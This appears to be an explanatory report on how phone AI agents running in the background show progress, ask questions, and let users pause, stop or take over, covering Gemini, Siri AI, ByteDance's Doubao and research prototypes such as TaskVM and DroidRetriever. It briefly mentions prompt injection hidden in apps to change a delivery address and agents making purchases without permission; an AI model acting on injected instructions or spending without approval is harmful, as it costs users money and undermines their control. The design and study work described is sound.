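This question has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the European Union. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, which also affects Google's treatment of rival agents. It says regulators rejected every proposal Apple made for launching Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". This is only Apple's account, and it does not explain which kinds of access were in dispute. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) confirms that Mac users in the EU would get Siri AI, while users in China would have to wait for regulatory approval on all devices.

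### Samsung

Samsung relies on Google's agent for errands of this kind. One UI 8.5, its version of Android for the Galaxy S26, lets owners choose between Gemini and an assistant from the AI search company Perplexity, according to SamMobile (2026). Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, also became more conversational, but SamMobile's example is changing the phone's settings by voice.

On a Galaxy S26, the owner holds down the side button and tells Gemini what to do. According to Google's *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26*, people can follow Gemini's progress live from their notifications and step in or stop the task. Samsung phones could show background work months before Google previewed Halo. Halo differs mainly in where the user has to look, since reading a notification usually means pulling down the panel at the top of the screen.

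Samsung's *Everyday Moments, Made Easier with Galaxy AI* describes how Gemini helps a user book a taxi. Gemini opens the app and prepares the ride, then the user approves it, as they would a grocery cart Gemini had filled.

At first, few apps worked with the feature. Android Central's *Google just gave Gemini the power to control apps* listed Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks in the United States, with the grocery service Instacart to follow. By July, when Samsung launched new folding phones, the feature worked with more than 40 apps, including some for restaurant bookings and event tickets, according to PhoneArena's *Galaxy AI just unleashed a lot more than a routine software update*.

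Samsung offers Perplexity as a choice, but that may matter less than it seems. Samsung makes the phone, so it could give Perplexity the same permission to operate apps that Gemini has. The offer alone doesn't show that it has done so.

### ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, released a phone agent that could operate most apps without their developers' agreement. The agent is called Doubao, like the company's chatbot, which Scientific American calls the most popular in China. It came on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that ManilaShaker described as an engineering prototype, sold online in China for 3,499 yuan (about $500).

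Doubao runs as part of the operating system and works by screen automation. App developers began blocking it within days. Li, Lv and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (2025) that when owners of the phone tried to use the agent in WeChat, China's main messaging app, they saw an error about an "abnormality in the login environment" and WeChat logged them out. Two banking apps also blocked the agent. According to ManilaShaker, so did the payment app Alipay, the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, and the food-delivery app Ele.me. People could still use those apps by hand, though some said their accounts had been frozen after they used the agent.

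ByteDance backed down and removed Doubao's ability to control WeChat, Tech Edition (2025) reported. It then barred the agent from financial apps and competitive games, and from collecting rewards meant for people.

The app owners had a plausible security reason for blocking the agent. In Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025), the cybersecurity specialist Yeoh Chai Yeow links the blocks to the simulated taps. If a bank detects software pressing buttons in its app, it cannot easily tell whether the customer requested the action or a thief installed the software. The owners also had a commercial reason, since an agent that goes straight to the cart skips the advertisements. WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied taking action against the phone in particular, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Security alone doesn't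 seem to explain which apps blocked the agent, because Tech Edition found that it still worked in Meituan, a food delivery app like Ele.me.

In that month, whether Doubao could do the grocery errand depended on the shop. It could probably have filled the cart in Meituan, but the user would have had to take over early in Ele.me or Taobao. They would also have had to pay by hand at any shop that sent them to Alipay. Some users would have had to take over unexpectedly. WeChat's error message did not mention an agent, so a person who had put the phone away could return to find themselves logged out and not know that Doubao was the cause. App owners may have changed their rules since. ByteDance planned to license the agent to other Chinese phone makers, who would face the same objections.

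Apple's approach avoids this conflict because a developer who offers an action has agreed to its use.

### The designs compared

In the table, "shipped" means people can use the feature on a phone they have bought, even if its maker calls it a test version. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Design | Availability | Who writes the status | Stays visible in other apps | Stops with one tap | Open to outside agents |
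|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Halo | Announced; probably not released by 4 December 2026 | The agent's app | Yes, unless the status bar is hidden or the user turns the icon off | No; a tap opens the agent's app | Promised for "supported agents"; conditions unknown |
| Gemini's progress notification on the Galaxy S26 | Shipped as a beta | Probably Gemini's app | In the notification panel; otherwise unknown | Has a stop control; number of taps unknown | Unknown, including for Perplexity |
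| Siri AI, short request | Shipped, but not on iPhones in the EU or China at launch | Siri | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Long-running app intent in iOS 27 | Shipped | The app doing the work; iOS draws it | Yes, if iOS gives it a place in the Dynamic Island | Yes on the Lock Screen; the Dynamic Island probably needs a touch and hold first | Any app, for its own actions |
| Live Activity designed by an app | Shipped | The app or its server | Yes, if iOS gives it a place in the Dynamic Island | Only if the app adds a stop button | Yes |
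| Doubao on the Nubia M153 | Shipped in limited numbers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

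## How does an agent ask a question, and how does the user stop it or take over?

A user can answer a background agent's question, approve an action, pause the agent, stop it, or take over the app. Products often don't make clear which of these five operations a control performs. A "Continue" button, for example, might supply an answer, authorize a payment, or end a pause. According to Google, Gemini keeps working in the background after the chat closes, so a user who closes the chat might wrongly assume that the agent has stopped.

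The operations affect the task's state differently. The state is everything the agent needs to continue: the goal, the user's answers, its place in the app and the effects of its actions so far.

| Operation | What the user decides | What must happen to the task's state |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A missing detail, such as which milk to buy | The agent adds the detail to the task and continues; the rest stays the same |
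| Approve | Whether one particular action may go ahead | The agent may perform that action once, with the details shown; if they change, it asks again |
| Pause | That the agent should wait | The agent starts no new action, but keeps its goal, its place and any open question |
| Stop | That the task is over | The agent drops its remaining steps and may no longer act; earlier effects remain, along with a record of them |
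| Takeover | To operate the app in person | The agent sends no more taps or text, and the app stays on the same page; if the user hands the task back, the agent reads the app again before acting |

An answer and an approval are easy to confuse because both can be a "yes". If the agent asks whether oat milk is all right and the user says yes, the user has not yet agreed to pay for it. An approval should cover one action with the details the user saw, such as twelve items for $84, delivered to the home address between seven and nine. If that delivery slot fills up and the next one costs $3 more, the agent needs a new approval.

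While the agent is paused, other customers keep buying milk and booking delivery slots, so after a long pause the agent has to check the stock, the slot and the price again.

When a user takes over and doesn't hand control back, the agent does nothing more, as if it had been stopped, but the user still wants to finish the errand. If the software closed the grocery app to end the agent's session, a user who had taken over at the checkout page would have to find that page again.

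### Gemini's controls on Android

Before Gemini opens an app, it may ask for more details and show an action plan for the user to confirm. The user can change the plan by typing a correction. Confirming the plan approves the general approach but not the price, which nobody knows yet. The user can also choose to allow screen automation always, never or only after a prompt each time. "Always allow" removes that prompt, but it only permits Gemini to operate apps and should not count as approval of any particular order.

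While Gemini works, Android shows a live notification with two controls, "View progress" and "Stop task". "View progress" opens a live view of the app, where the user can tap "Take control" and operate it. Stopping the task takes one tap from the visible notification but two in the chat, "Stop response" and then "Stop task". Someone in a hurry could tap only "Stop response" and think the task had stopped.

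Gemini may also pause and ask the user to take control for steps that Google lists as entering passwords or payment details, signing in, creating an account and finalizing a transaction. For some other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing the delivery address, it aims to ask for confirmation and then perform the action itself.

A grocery order should therefore end with the user pressing the shop's own payment button. This takes more effort than tapping "yes", but the user sees the total and address in the shop's own checkout. The safeguard may fail, since Google also lists purchases without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. Google also lists the mistake of asking the user to take over a step that Gemini can normally do. A user who gets several needless requests may start treating them all as a nuisance, including the one for the payment.

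Google tells users to take control and type passwords or card numbers into the app, not the chat. The help page does not specify whether Gemini keeps capturing the app's screen while the user types.

The instructions online in June 2026 don't mention a pause button. They explain how to take control, but not how to hand the task back. Gemini must be able to resume in some cases, because signing in is rarely the last step of a task. But a user who signs in and puts the phone away can't tell from the instructions whether Gemini will continue or wait for another tap.

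### How much of the app to show with a question

A question in a notification may leave out something the user needs to answer it. For example, "Replace the milk with oat milk?" is harder to answer if the oat milk comes in five sizes at different prices and the notification doesn't list them.

*AgentLens* (Kim, Joung and colleagues, 2026) studied how a phone agent should appear when it needs the user. In the early design research, people preferred an agent that works in the background and shows something when it needs them. The best kind of display depended on the task.

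AgentLens therefore chooses whether to show the app's full screen, part of that screen, or a new interface that a model generates for the question. The display appears over whatever the user is doing. For the milk, the full screen would be the shop's page of substitutes. A partial view might show just the two most likely substitutes, and a generated panel could have buttons for "Oat milk, $4" and "Leave it out".

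The generated panel is probably the quickest to use, but it gives the user the least to check and depends on the agent having read the page correctly. If the agent mistook a six-pack for a single carton, the button would repeat that mistake. The partial view would still show the shop's own picture and price, so the user might notice. A preference for one display is evidence that people find it convenient, but not that it helps them catch more mistakes.

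### Stopping the grocery order at three moments

Stopping the agent prevents its next action but does not reverse earlier ones. Their effects are already in the shop's records, which Gemini can change only by using the app again.

A user may stop an agent before it has checked what its last action did. Android allows two seconds for the screen to settle after a tap. If the user presses stop during that time, the grocery app has already received the tap, but the agent has not yet read the result. An accurate interface would show "Stopping", check the app once more, and only then report what happened. The system can allow this check after blocking further taps because reading the screen doesn't change the order.

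If the user presses stop after the agent has found last week's order but before it has copied the items to the cart, there is nothing to undo, and the message could be "Stopped. Your cart has not changed." The agent must check the cart before showing this message. If it had tapped "Reorder" just before the user pressed stop, the items could appear in the cart a second after the message.

If the user stops the agent after it has copied the order, the cart still contains eleven items, since the milk is sold out. A truthful message would be "Stopped. 11 items from last week's order are still in your cart. You have not paid." The interface could offer to remove the items, but should not do it automatically. The agent would have to keep tapping just after the user told it to stop, perhaps because it was tapping the wrong things. The user may also want to keep the items and finish the order by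 hand.

Removing only the items the agent added is harder than emptying the cart. If the user had already added dishwasher tablets, the agent must leave them in. If the cart already had one box of eggs and the agent added another, it must remove only one. It can do this only if it recorded the cart's contents before it started.

The agent may have changed other things, such as the delivery slot or the address. Google warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an app, message or web page for an agent to read and obey. One of its examples is changing the delivery address. If the stop message covered only the cart, the changed address would remain for the next order.

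Once the agent has sent the payment, stopping the agent does not cancel the order. The message should make that clear: "Stopped, but the shop already has your order and your $84. The order still stands." Cancelling the order takes a new request, which the shop may accept, refuse or charge for. If the user presses stop before the shop has replied, the message must show that the result is unknown: "Stopped. The payment went out, but the shop has not confirmed the order. Check your orders before trying again." "Task cancelled" would be true of the agent's task, but the user could easily think the groceries had been cancelled, order again from another shop and receive both deliveries.

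### A task state that the user can edit

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far the agent can undo them. An action is reversible if ordinary use of the app can completely restore the earlier situation, as when someone clears a draft. It is compensatable if another action can offset its effect without erasing it. A correction can follow a mistaken message, but people have still read the mistake. An action is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier situation, and one of the paper's examples is a completed payment. In the grocery errand, filling the cart is reversible, and placing the order may be compensatable while the shop still accepts cancellations.

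Their prototype, TaskVM, shows this information next to the live app. Instead of editing the agent's list of steps, the user edits the result they want. The interface has three kinds of field:

- The desired state contains what the agent should bring about, such as last week's twelve items and delivery tonight.
- The preservation scope contains what must stay the same, such as the delivery address and the dishwasher tablets.
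- The observed state contains what the apps currently show on their screens.

TaskVM counts the task as complete only if the observed state satisfies both the desired state and the preservation scope. A cart with all twelve items would fail if the address had changed. The agent cannot declare success by itself, so a separate checker, which does not share the agent's reasoning, compares fresh screenshots with the fields. In the experiments, the agent and checker used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation does not rule out shared errors. If both misread the six-pack in the same way, the checker would approve it.

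When the user presses pause, TaskVM stops between steps. Every run has a number, which increases when the user changes the goal or a field. TaskVM then discards any action the model was still working out under the old number. For example, if the user changes the order to oat milk while the model is working out a tap on "add whole milk", TaskVM doesn't send the tap. It cannot recall a tap it has already sent. Before rolling anything back, TaskVM lists the steps it can restore and marks those it can't.

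Yang and colleagues first tested TaskVM without human participants, on 36 tasks in simulated apps. It met every requirement in 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly from screenshots and 17 for one that wrote a plan first. That lead is small, and TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, against roughly four for the screenshot agent. TaskVM halted correctly in all 36 tasks. When a task required undoing something, it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. The other agents failed all 8 of their trials, but they had no command for restoring anything, so the comparison mostly shows that TaskVM has this feature. In another 18, harder tasks, TaskVM failed one, which also required a rollback.

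Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded runs, in which the agent took the same actions in both interfaces. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to stop and redirect the agent at 5.68 with TaskVM and 4.43 with chat. Eleven people used TaskVM's on-screen rollback control a total of 17 times, including 13 times in tasks that did not ask for it. Only two people rolled anything back through the chat.

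People were no better at correcting the agent with TaskVM than with chat, though. Yang and colleagues scored 35 attempts with each interface, and in both cases 18 ended with the right result. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface had no bearing on success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened, but someone who is good at intervening should tend to succeed with both interfaces. Something in the experiment's design, perhaps the order of the tasks, may have had more influence than the interface. The ratings show that people felt more in control with TaskVM, but the study doesn't establish whether they were.

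Fourteen participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model and tasks of their own. They found the work easy, but they had no other interface to compare it with. They had also preferred TaskVM in the earlier study, rating its workload almost 25 points lower than the chat's on a 100-point scale, while the participants who did not return had rated the two about the same.

All three tests used simulated apps, where no shop can refuse a cancellation or keep a delivery fee. TaskVM is also a three-panel console, which could hardly fit in a status bar, and someone reordering groceries may not want to list everything that has to stay the same. A phone could fill in some of that list by default, starting with the address and whatever was in the cart before the agent began.

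### Taking over and handing back

DroidRetriever (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a research agent that collects information from phone apps, for example to find out which of two delivery services has the earlier pickup time. It is meant for people who want to leave the agent alone and step in occasionally. A progress map shows the parts of the task and the screens the agent has visited. Coloured borders mark the current screen, the pages the agent has saved and the places where the user intervened, so someone returning to the task can see how the agent reached the current screen without reading a long log.

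A model also checks each screen for personal information, payments and other risks such as deleting files. If it finds any of these, the agent pauses, the phone vibrates, and a notification prompts the user to take over. The user can also press a button to take over at any other time, operate the app by hand, and then press "Return to Auto".

DroidRetriever does not record what the user does while in control, which protects passwords. The agent marks the intervention in its history and works out its progress again from the current screen.

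One screen may be enough when the agent is looking for a pickup time. In a grocery order, the user could have changed something on a page that is no longer visible. Before acting again, the agent would have to look up:

- whether an order already exists, because the user may have paid
- which account is signed in
- the items and quantities in the cart
- the address, delivery slot and total
- whether its own open question still matters

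The order history comes first because a mistake there could mean paying twice. Any approval given before the takeover should also lapse, because the user may have changed what it covered.

After a takeover, the agent has to treat differences that appeared during it as the user's decisions and update the goal to match. Suppose the user removes the flour from the cart because there is plenty at home. An agent still following its original instructions could read the cart correctly, compare it with last week's order, and put the flour back as if correcting an error. Updating the goal would, in TaskVM's terms, move "no flour" into the preservation scope. If the agent can't tell whether the user removed the flour or the shop ran out, it should ask.

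Bian and colleagues evaluated DroidRetriever on 35 tasks in 24 apps, with 51 participants in three studies. For 13 of the tasks, 16 people and the system extracted information from fixed screenshots, so no agent was operating an app. The other 22 tasks ran on a real phone, with 22 participants. Another 13 people then tried those 22 tasks or variations on them and were interviewed.

Without help, DroidRetriever's agent reached the right pages in 77% of the 22 live tasks. When people could step in, they did so in about a third of tasks, typically once or twice and for two or three steps. Nearly two thirds of their interventions corrected an error, such as a pop-up that the agent had handled badly. In one in eight interventions, the agent could have recovered on its own, but people didn't trust it to. One in ten ended a search that had already found enough. DroidRetriever has a stop button for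 this, which produces a report from whatever the agent has collected. Stopping early is less of a problem in an information task than in a shopping task, because partial results are still useful and no items are left in a cart.

In the interviews, 12 of the 13 people named the progress display and the ability to take over at any moment as the most valuable features. Most preferred making a correction by hand on the phone to explaining it in words, and one compared taking over to freeing a robot vacuum from a corner. They wanted to handle passwords, verification codes and payments themselves. Some thought repeated requests about less sensitive data, such as location, were unnecessary.

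These numbers come from young adults who knew they were testing an agent and could check on it at any time. The first two groups were recruited at a university. Someone with the phone in a pocket would probably intervene less often, and later. None of the tasks involved buying anything, so a mistake wasted a few minutes at most. The studies also did not measure how often the automatic pause caught a risky screen. That would be one of the most important figures for a grocery agent, because a user who relies on the pause will not be watching when it fails.

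### When nobody answers

A user may be driving or asleep when the agent asks about the milk. The agent can wait, let the question expire, or take a safe default, meaning a choice that does little harm if it is wrong.

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue for waiting when the question allows it. They propose keeping one lasting record for each task, with its goal, constraints, observed state, available actions and history. The agent attaches its questions to this record, which the user sees when they check on the task. Someone who opens the grocery task to check the delivery time would also see the milk question and the controls for answering it. In an ordinary chat, they might have to scroll back through the messages to find the question.

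*Calm Agent* presents a desktop prototype, Orvlet, that shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the agent lacks information, Orvlet marks the request as needing input and shows the question at the edge without moving the cursor into a reply box, so the user can keep typing. The question stays until the user reads or dismisses it. *Calm Agent* argues for this design without a user study. Its examples are playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, checking a software project's popularity and comparing share prices. None of them spends money, so a missed question would do little damage.

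Jin and colleagues suggest a stronger signal for decisions that cannot wait. They don't specify what the agent should do if the user misses that signal too. The right response depends on what the agent is asking for.

A request to pay should expire. The agent should not treat silence as consent, and a late approval would apply to a price and a delivery slot that may no longer exist. If the user taps "Pay $84" the next morning, the agent should check the cart again and ask the user to approve the new total. The old notification should also show that the request has expired, or the user may think the offer still stands.

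If the user doesn't answer a question about a substitute, the agent can follow a default, provided that the user knows about it beforehand and can reverse it. The agent might write, "Milk sold out. Without an answer by 7:30, it stays off the list." It can then finish preparing the cart before orders close at eight, and the user can still add oat milk when they pay. Leaving an item out is usually safer than replacing it, since someone in the household may be allergic to the substitute. But leaving out baby formula may be riskier if the household has run out. Gemini's action plan would be a good place to settle this, because the user is still paying attention then and could add "if the formula is sold out, call me".

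Some questions have no safe default answer. If the agent cannot tell which of two addresses is right, either choice could send the food to an empty house. It should leave the order unfinished and keep the question open until the delivery slot passes, then report that it missed the slot.

Google does not explain how long Gemini waits for an answer, but it warns that items may remain in the cart if the user never completes an order. For example, a user who leaves a grocery order unfinished and repeats the request a few days later could end up with two of everything if the agent doesn't check the cart first.

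## When should an agent interrupt its user?

A background agent has to weigh the attention a question takes from the user against the chance of a wrong order if it doesn't ask. Eric Horvitz worked out how to make this comparison in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people make appointments from their e-mail.

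When someone opened a message, LookOut used the wording to estimate how likely they were to want an appointment. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high, and asked the user first if it was in between.

Horvitz used expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, to set the boundaries between doing nothing, asking and acting. Opening the calendar helps a user who wants an appointment and annoys one who doesn't, while a question is usually a small nuisance to both. As the probability that the user wants an appointment rises, asking becomes better than doing nothing, and eventually acting becomes better than asking.

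### The ask-or-act rule

A background agent already has its task, so it mostly needs to decide whether to ask the user or act. A simple model of this decision measures errors and interruptions by how much of the user's time they take. Let p be the chance that the agent's choice is right, E the minutes lost to an error, I the minutes lost to an interruption, and r the share of errors that a question would catch.

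If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it asks, the user always pays I, and the errors that the question fails to catch still cost (1 − p) × (1 − r) × E. Subtracting one from the other shows that the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × r × E > I

This is Horvitz's boundary between asking and acting, on the assumption that a question costs the same whether or not the agent was right.

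Suppose a question about the groceries takes half a minute and catches every error, so I = 0.5 and r = 1. The invented figures below show how the rule treats two decisions the agent is equally sure about.

| Decision | Agent's estimate of p | Cost of an error | Expected saving from asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery slot | 0.9 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| Milk brand | 0.9 | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes | Choose without asking |
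| Delivery slot, with an overconfident agent | 0.98 | 20 minutes | 0.4 minutes | Choose without asking |

In the last row, the agent estimates that it is 98% likely to be right, but the true figure is still 90%. It doesn't ask the user, who loses two minutes on average instead of half a minute. Because no question appeared, the user may not suspect a problem with the agent's judgement.

Asking about the delivery slot is justified whenever p is below 97.5%, so the agent has to know whether it is right 97% or 98% of the time. It could hardly learn this from one household, because a family that orders every week takes about two years to place 100 orders, and the difference between two mistakes and three could easily be luck. The agent's maker would have to check the agent's confidence against the results of orders from many users.

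A question is also less useful if people answer it badly. They may not understand it, or may tap "yes" without reading, which becomes more likely as prompts become familiar. If asking about the delivery slot catches only a quarter of errors, it saves the user half a minute on average but also takes half a minute, so the user gains nothing. "Is this delivery all right?" could well perform that badly. "Tonight at seven, or tomorrow at nine?" should catch more errors because it shows the user the times to choose between.

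The agent can sometimes reduce E instead of asking. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help because the user doesn't have to undo a bad guess. A grocery agent could similarly fill the cart and let the user choose the slot at checkout, when they have to look at the order anyway.

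### When the user is away

The rule so far assumes that the user answers immediately. If the agent has to stop and wait, the right side of the rule becomes I + D, where D is the expected loss from the delay.

Suppose the phone will be in a bag for the next hour, and there is a one in ten chance that tonight's delivery slots will all fill up in that time. If they do, the user will spend 40 minutes going to the shop, so D is a tenth of that, or four minutes. On average, asking and waiting would take four and a half minutes of the user's time and save two, so the agent should book the slot the user would most likely choose.

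The agent can still tell the user which slot it chose. If the shop allows changes and there is an even chance that the user reads the message in time, r is 0.5 and the message saves one minute on average, which is more than the half minute it takes to read. The agent also loses no time waiting for a reply. Asking after a reversible step can therefore be better than asking before it or saying nothing.

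If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew it after a period that depended on how likely they were to want its help. This works for an offer of help, because ignoring the offer changes nothing for the user. But a grocery agent that withdrew its question about which slot to book would still have to choose one.

### What experiments say about the cost of interrupting

The value of I depends partly on the moment. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted 12 people while they planned routes, edited documents and sorted e-mail. They predicted the best and worst moments to interrupt using earlier measurements of people's pupil size, which indicates mental effort, at each step of such tasks. In route planning, the best moment came after the person had worked out the second route and before they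 chose between the two. The worst came between remembering a number and typing it into a table.

An experimenter watched each person's screen from another computer and interrupted them with a short news article, for which they had to choose a title. Afterwards, people took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume their work if the article had arrived at a predicted best moment, 5.66 seconds at a random moment and 6.69 seconds at a predicted worst moment.

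The evidence on annoyance was weaker. The average annoyance rating was 1.69 for interruptions at the best moments, 2.07 at the worst and 2.35 at random ones, compared with 1.26 without an interruption. The differences between the best moments and the others fell just short of statistical significance. Interruptions at random moments were also rated more annoying than those at the supposedly worst ones, so mental effort cannot be the whole explanation.

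*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports a larger experiment with 50 people. Everyone did the same short tasks, such as adding numbers, answering questions about a text and filling in a form, and received the same interruptions, which were a news summary or a decision about shares. Half the people were interrupted in the middle of a task and the other half between tasks, so any difference between the groups should come from the timing rather than the extra work.

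People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer to complete their tasks, which is roughly one to eight seconds because the main tasks took about 30 seconds each. They made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much.

Based on these experiments, a reasonable guess for I is half a minute. Bailey and Konstan designed their interruptions to take about 20 seconds, and people then need a few seconds to find their place again. A milk question with two buttons should be quicker, unless the user has to open another app to answer it.

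Timing should probably rarely decide whether an agent asks. In Iqbal and Bailey's experiment, moving an interruption from the worst moment to the best saved less than five seconds, which would not make the question about milk worthwhile. But a short delay does almost no harm, so an agent that has decided to ask should usually wait for a pause. Avoiding extra errors is a better reason to wait than saving those seconds. Someone interrupted while using a map might take a wrong turn, which could be worse than getting the wrong milk.

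#### Finding a pause on a phone

Software first has to detect such a pause, which researchers call a breakpoint. In earlier controlled studies, people scheduled the interruptions by hand, as Iqbal and Bailey note in *Oasis*. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested statistical models for detecting breakpoints automatically. The models found breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble distinguishing three sizes of breakpoint. In a second study, people reacted faster to notifications delivered at breakpoints and were less frustrated by them.

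*A Framework for Intelligent Notification Management in Multitasking Domains* reports that interruptions are more or less disruptive depending on the size of the breakpoint. Moving from one e-mail to the next is probably a small breakpoint, and closing the mail program a large one. An agent could hold a question about tomorrow's order until a large breakpoint, but it may have to use the next small one to ask about a slot that is filling up.

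Most of this research used desktop computers, but *Towards Attention-aware Adaptive Notification on Smart Phones*, by Okoshi, Nozaki and colleagues, describes Attelia, a system that looks for breakpoints in a person's phone use and delivers notifications then. Such a system would be better built into Android than into the agent's app, because Android detects when the user changes apps or stops typing. But Halo's published interface has no field for urgency, so Android couldn't determine which questions can wait.

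An agent also can't learn much from breakpoints in phone use about a user who has put the phone away. That person may be asleep, talking to somebody, or bored on a train and happy to answer a question.

#### Phone notifications in daily life

People get dozens of phone notifications a day and usually attend to them within minutes. An agent's question will therefore arrive among many other notifications, but it will often get a prompt answer, so D may be small during the day.

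Withholding notifications can also cause problems. People who go without them can feel less connected to others and worry about not replying as quickly as others expect. *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people rely on notifications to manage their tasks and time, even though a continuous stream can overwhelm them. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded people's computer use for two weeks to study how they kept track of new e-mail with and without alerts. A user who hears nothing from a grocery agent may keep opening the app to check on it, and these checks also interrupt the user at times the agent can't control.

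Letting people choose in advance when an agent can interrupt them may not help much. In field experiments with text messages, people were no more receptive at times they had scheduled themselves than at random times, but the content of the message made a significant difference. An agent that has to wait until six o'clock to ask questions would also be too late to ask about a delivery slot that disappears at five.

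Grouping questions is more promising for an agent, because it changes which questions are worth asking. On its own, the question about milk saves 0.2 minutes but takes 0.5. If the agent is already asking about the delivery slot, though, the user has already turned from the map to the grocery order. Adding the milk to the same message might take only five more seconds, or 0.08 minutes, which is less than the 0.2 it saves. The agent should therefore keep a list of small questions and include them when a larger one justifies an interruption, but it shouldn't delay the larger question to look for more small ones.

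### What people told Apple's researchers

The rule needs a value for E, and people judge how serious an error is by more than the minutes it wastes. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, an Apple study, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked people what they wanted from an agent while they watched one work. In the study, a "computer use agent" is an agent that works by screen automation, on websites as well as in apps.

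The researchers reviewed nine existing agents and interviewed eight specialists in design and AI. From this they listed 21 things for designers to consider, from how a user phrases a request to how the agent reports an error. They then tested the list with 20 people in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched the "agent" move a mouse around a web page, while a researcher in another room controlled the mouse.

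*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 20 Apple employees: 14 engineers, three designers and three product managers. All had at least read about computer use agents or seen a demonstration. In 90-minute sessions, half the participants booked holiday accommodation on Airbnb and half shopped on Apple's website.

The tasks included deliberate problems, such as a request for a trip to Springfield, which could mean any of several places. The agent got stuck in a loop looking for a yellow iPad mini, which the shop didn't offer, and in other tasks it chose the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. It also reached the point of paying for a booking and opened a chat with customer service.

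#### Risk

Participants consistently wanted the agent to get permission before doing anything irreversible. One gave the example of buying something that can't be cancelled. Participants also wanted a warning before the agent put them in contact with another person. One found it "a bit scary" when the agent seemed about to start a voice call.

They did not want to confirm every step. One preferred to hear nothing until the agent had signed in, added the payment method and reached the last button. Another thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over expensive purchases. In the rule, a good record raises p and a high price raises E.

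#### Familiarity

People were more comfortable leaving an agent alone in an interface they knew well. One participant who imagined registering a bus card for the first time wanted the agent to go step by step, even though they admitted that the task was not high-stakes.

An unfamiliar task can affect every term in the simple rule, although the rule has no separate term for unfamiliarity. The agent may have no past choices to learn from, which lowers p. A user who doesn't know what the finished registration should look like may not notice a mistake until the card fails on the bus, which raises E. That user may also be worse at answering questions, which lowers r. So when a task is unfamiliar, the agent has reason to explain the choice as well as ask about it.

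#### Silent assumptions

Participants disagreed about whether the agent should resolve an ambiguous request by itself. Some accepted a guess if the possible results were similar. One expected the agent to know which Springfield to choose, as a human assistant would. Others objected to the agent choosing without telling them, especially when they were still exploring. One worried about ending up on the page for one product without ever learning that another had the same name.

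An agent's wrong assumption is harder to correct when the agent doesn't announce it, because the user has to discover it first. If the agent writes "Using your home address" in the order summary, the user can catch the mistake right away; otherwise, they may not find out until the food arrives at the wrong house. Several participants wanted the agent to report these decisions but had no interest in steps where it had only one button to press.

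Some participants pointed out that an interrupt button is little use to someone who isn't watching. One suggested that the agent could detect whether the user was paying attention. If so, it could discuss low-risk choices with them, and otherwise it could make those choices itself and report them later. For risky steps, participants wanted the agent to hand control back to the user, even if the user was away.

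Cheng and colleagues tested only browser tasks, not background work on phones, and they call for further tests on mobile devices. Participants had the agent's screen in front of them throughout, so their remarks about doing something else while it worked were predictions. People who think they would welcome a question may feel differently when it arrives during dinner. Because the participants were Apple employees talking to Apple researchers, the study is better evidence of which concerns exist than of how common they are.

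### Agents trained to ask

Since 2025, researchers have been training phone agents to recognize when they need the user. *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Alibaba, collected about 80,000 screenshots as people explored apps on Huawei and Xiaomi phones. Annotators picked out 975 showing moments when an agent should involve the user, such as sign-ins, permission requests, payments, file deletions and confusing pop-ups. In one example, the agent has entered 200 yuan as a cash gift for a family chat and has to check with the user before sending it.

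Ai and colleagues trained a small model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate annotated examples, including 3,000 ordinary ones that didn't require asking the user. In the second, it made its own attempts, and a program rewarded it for choosing the right kind of action and getting the details right. The model could choose from nine actions, including tapping, swiping and "call the user".

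In a test with 190 instructions, the trained model asked a correct question at the right time in 52.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the best other model. It completed only 7.9% of the tasks, which shows that a model can learn when to ask without becoming good at the tasks themselves. Ai and colleagues wrote every instruction so that it called for a question, so the test is a poor guide to how often the agent would ask needlessly.

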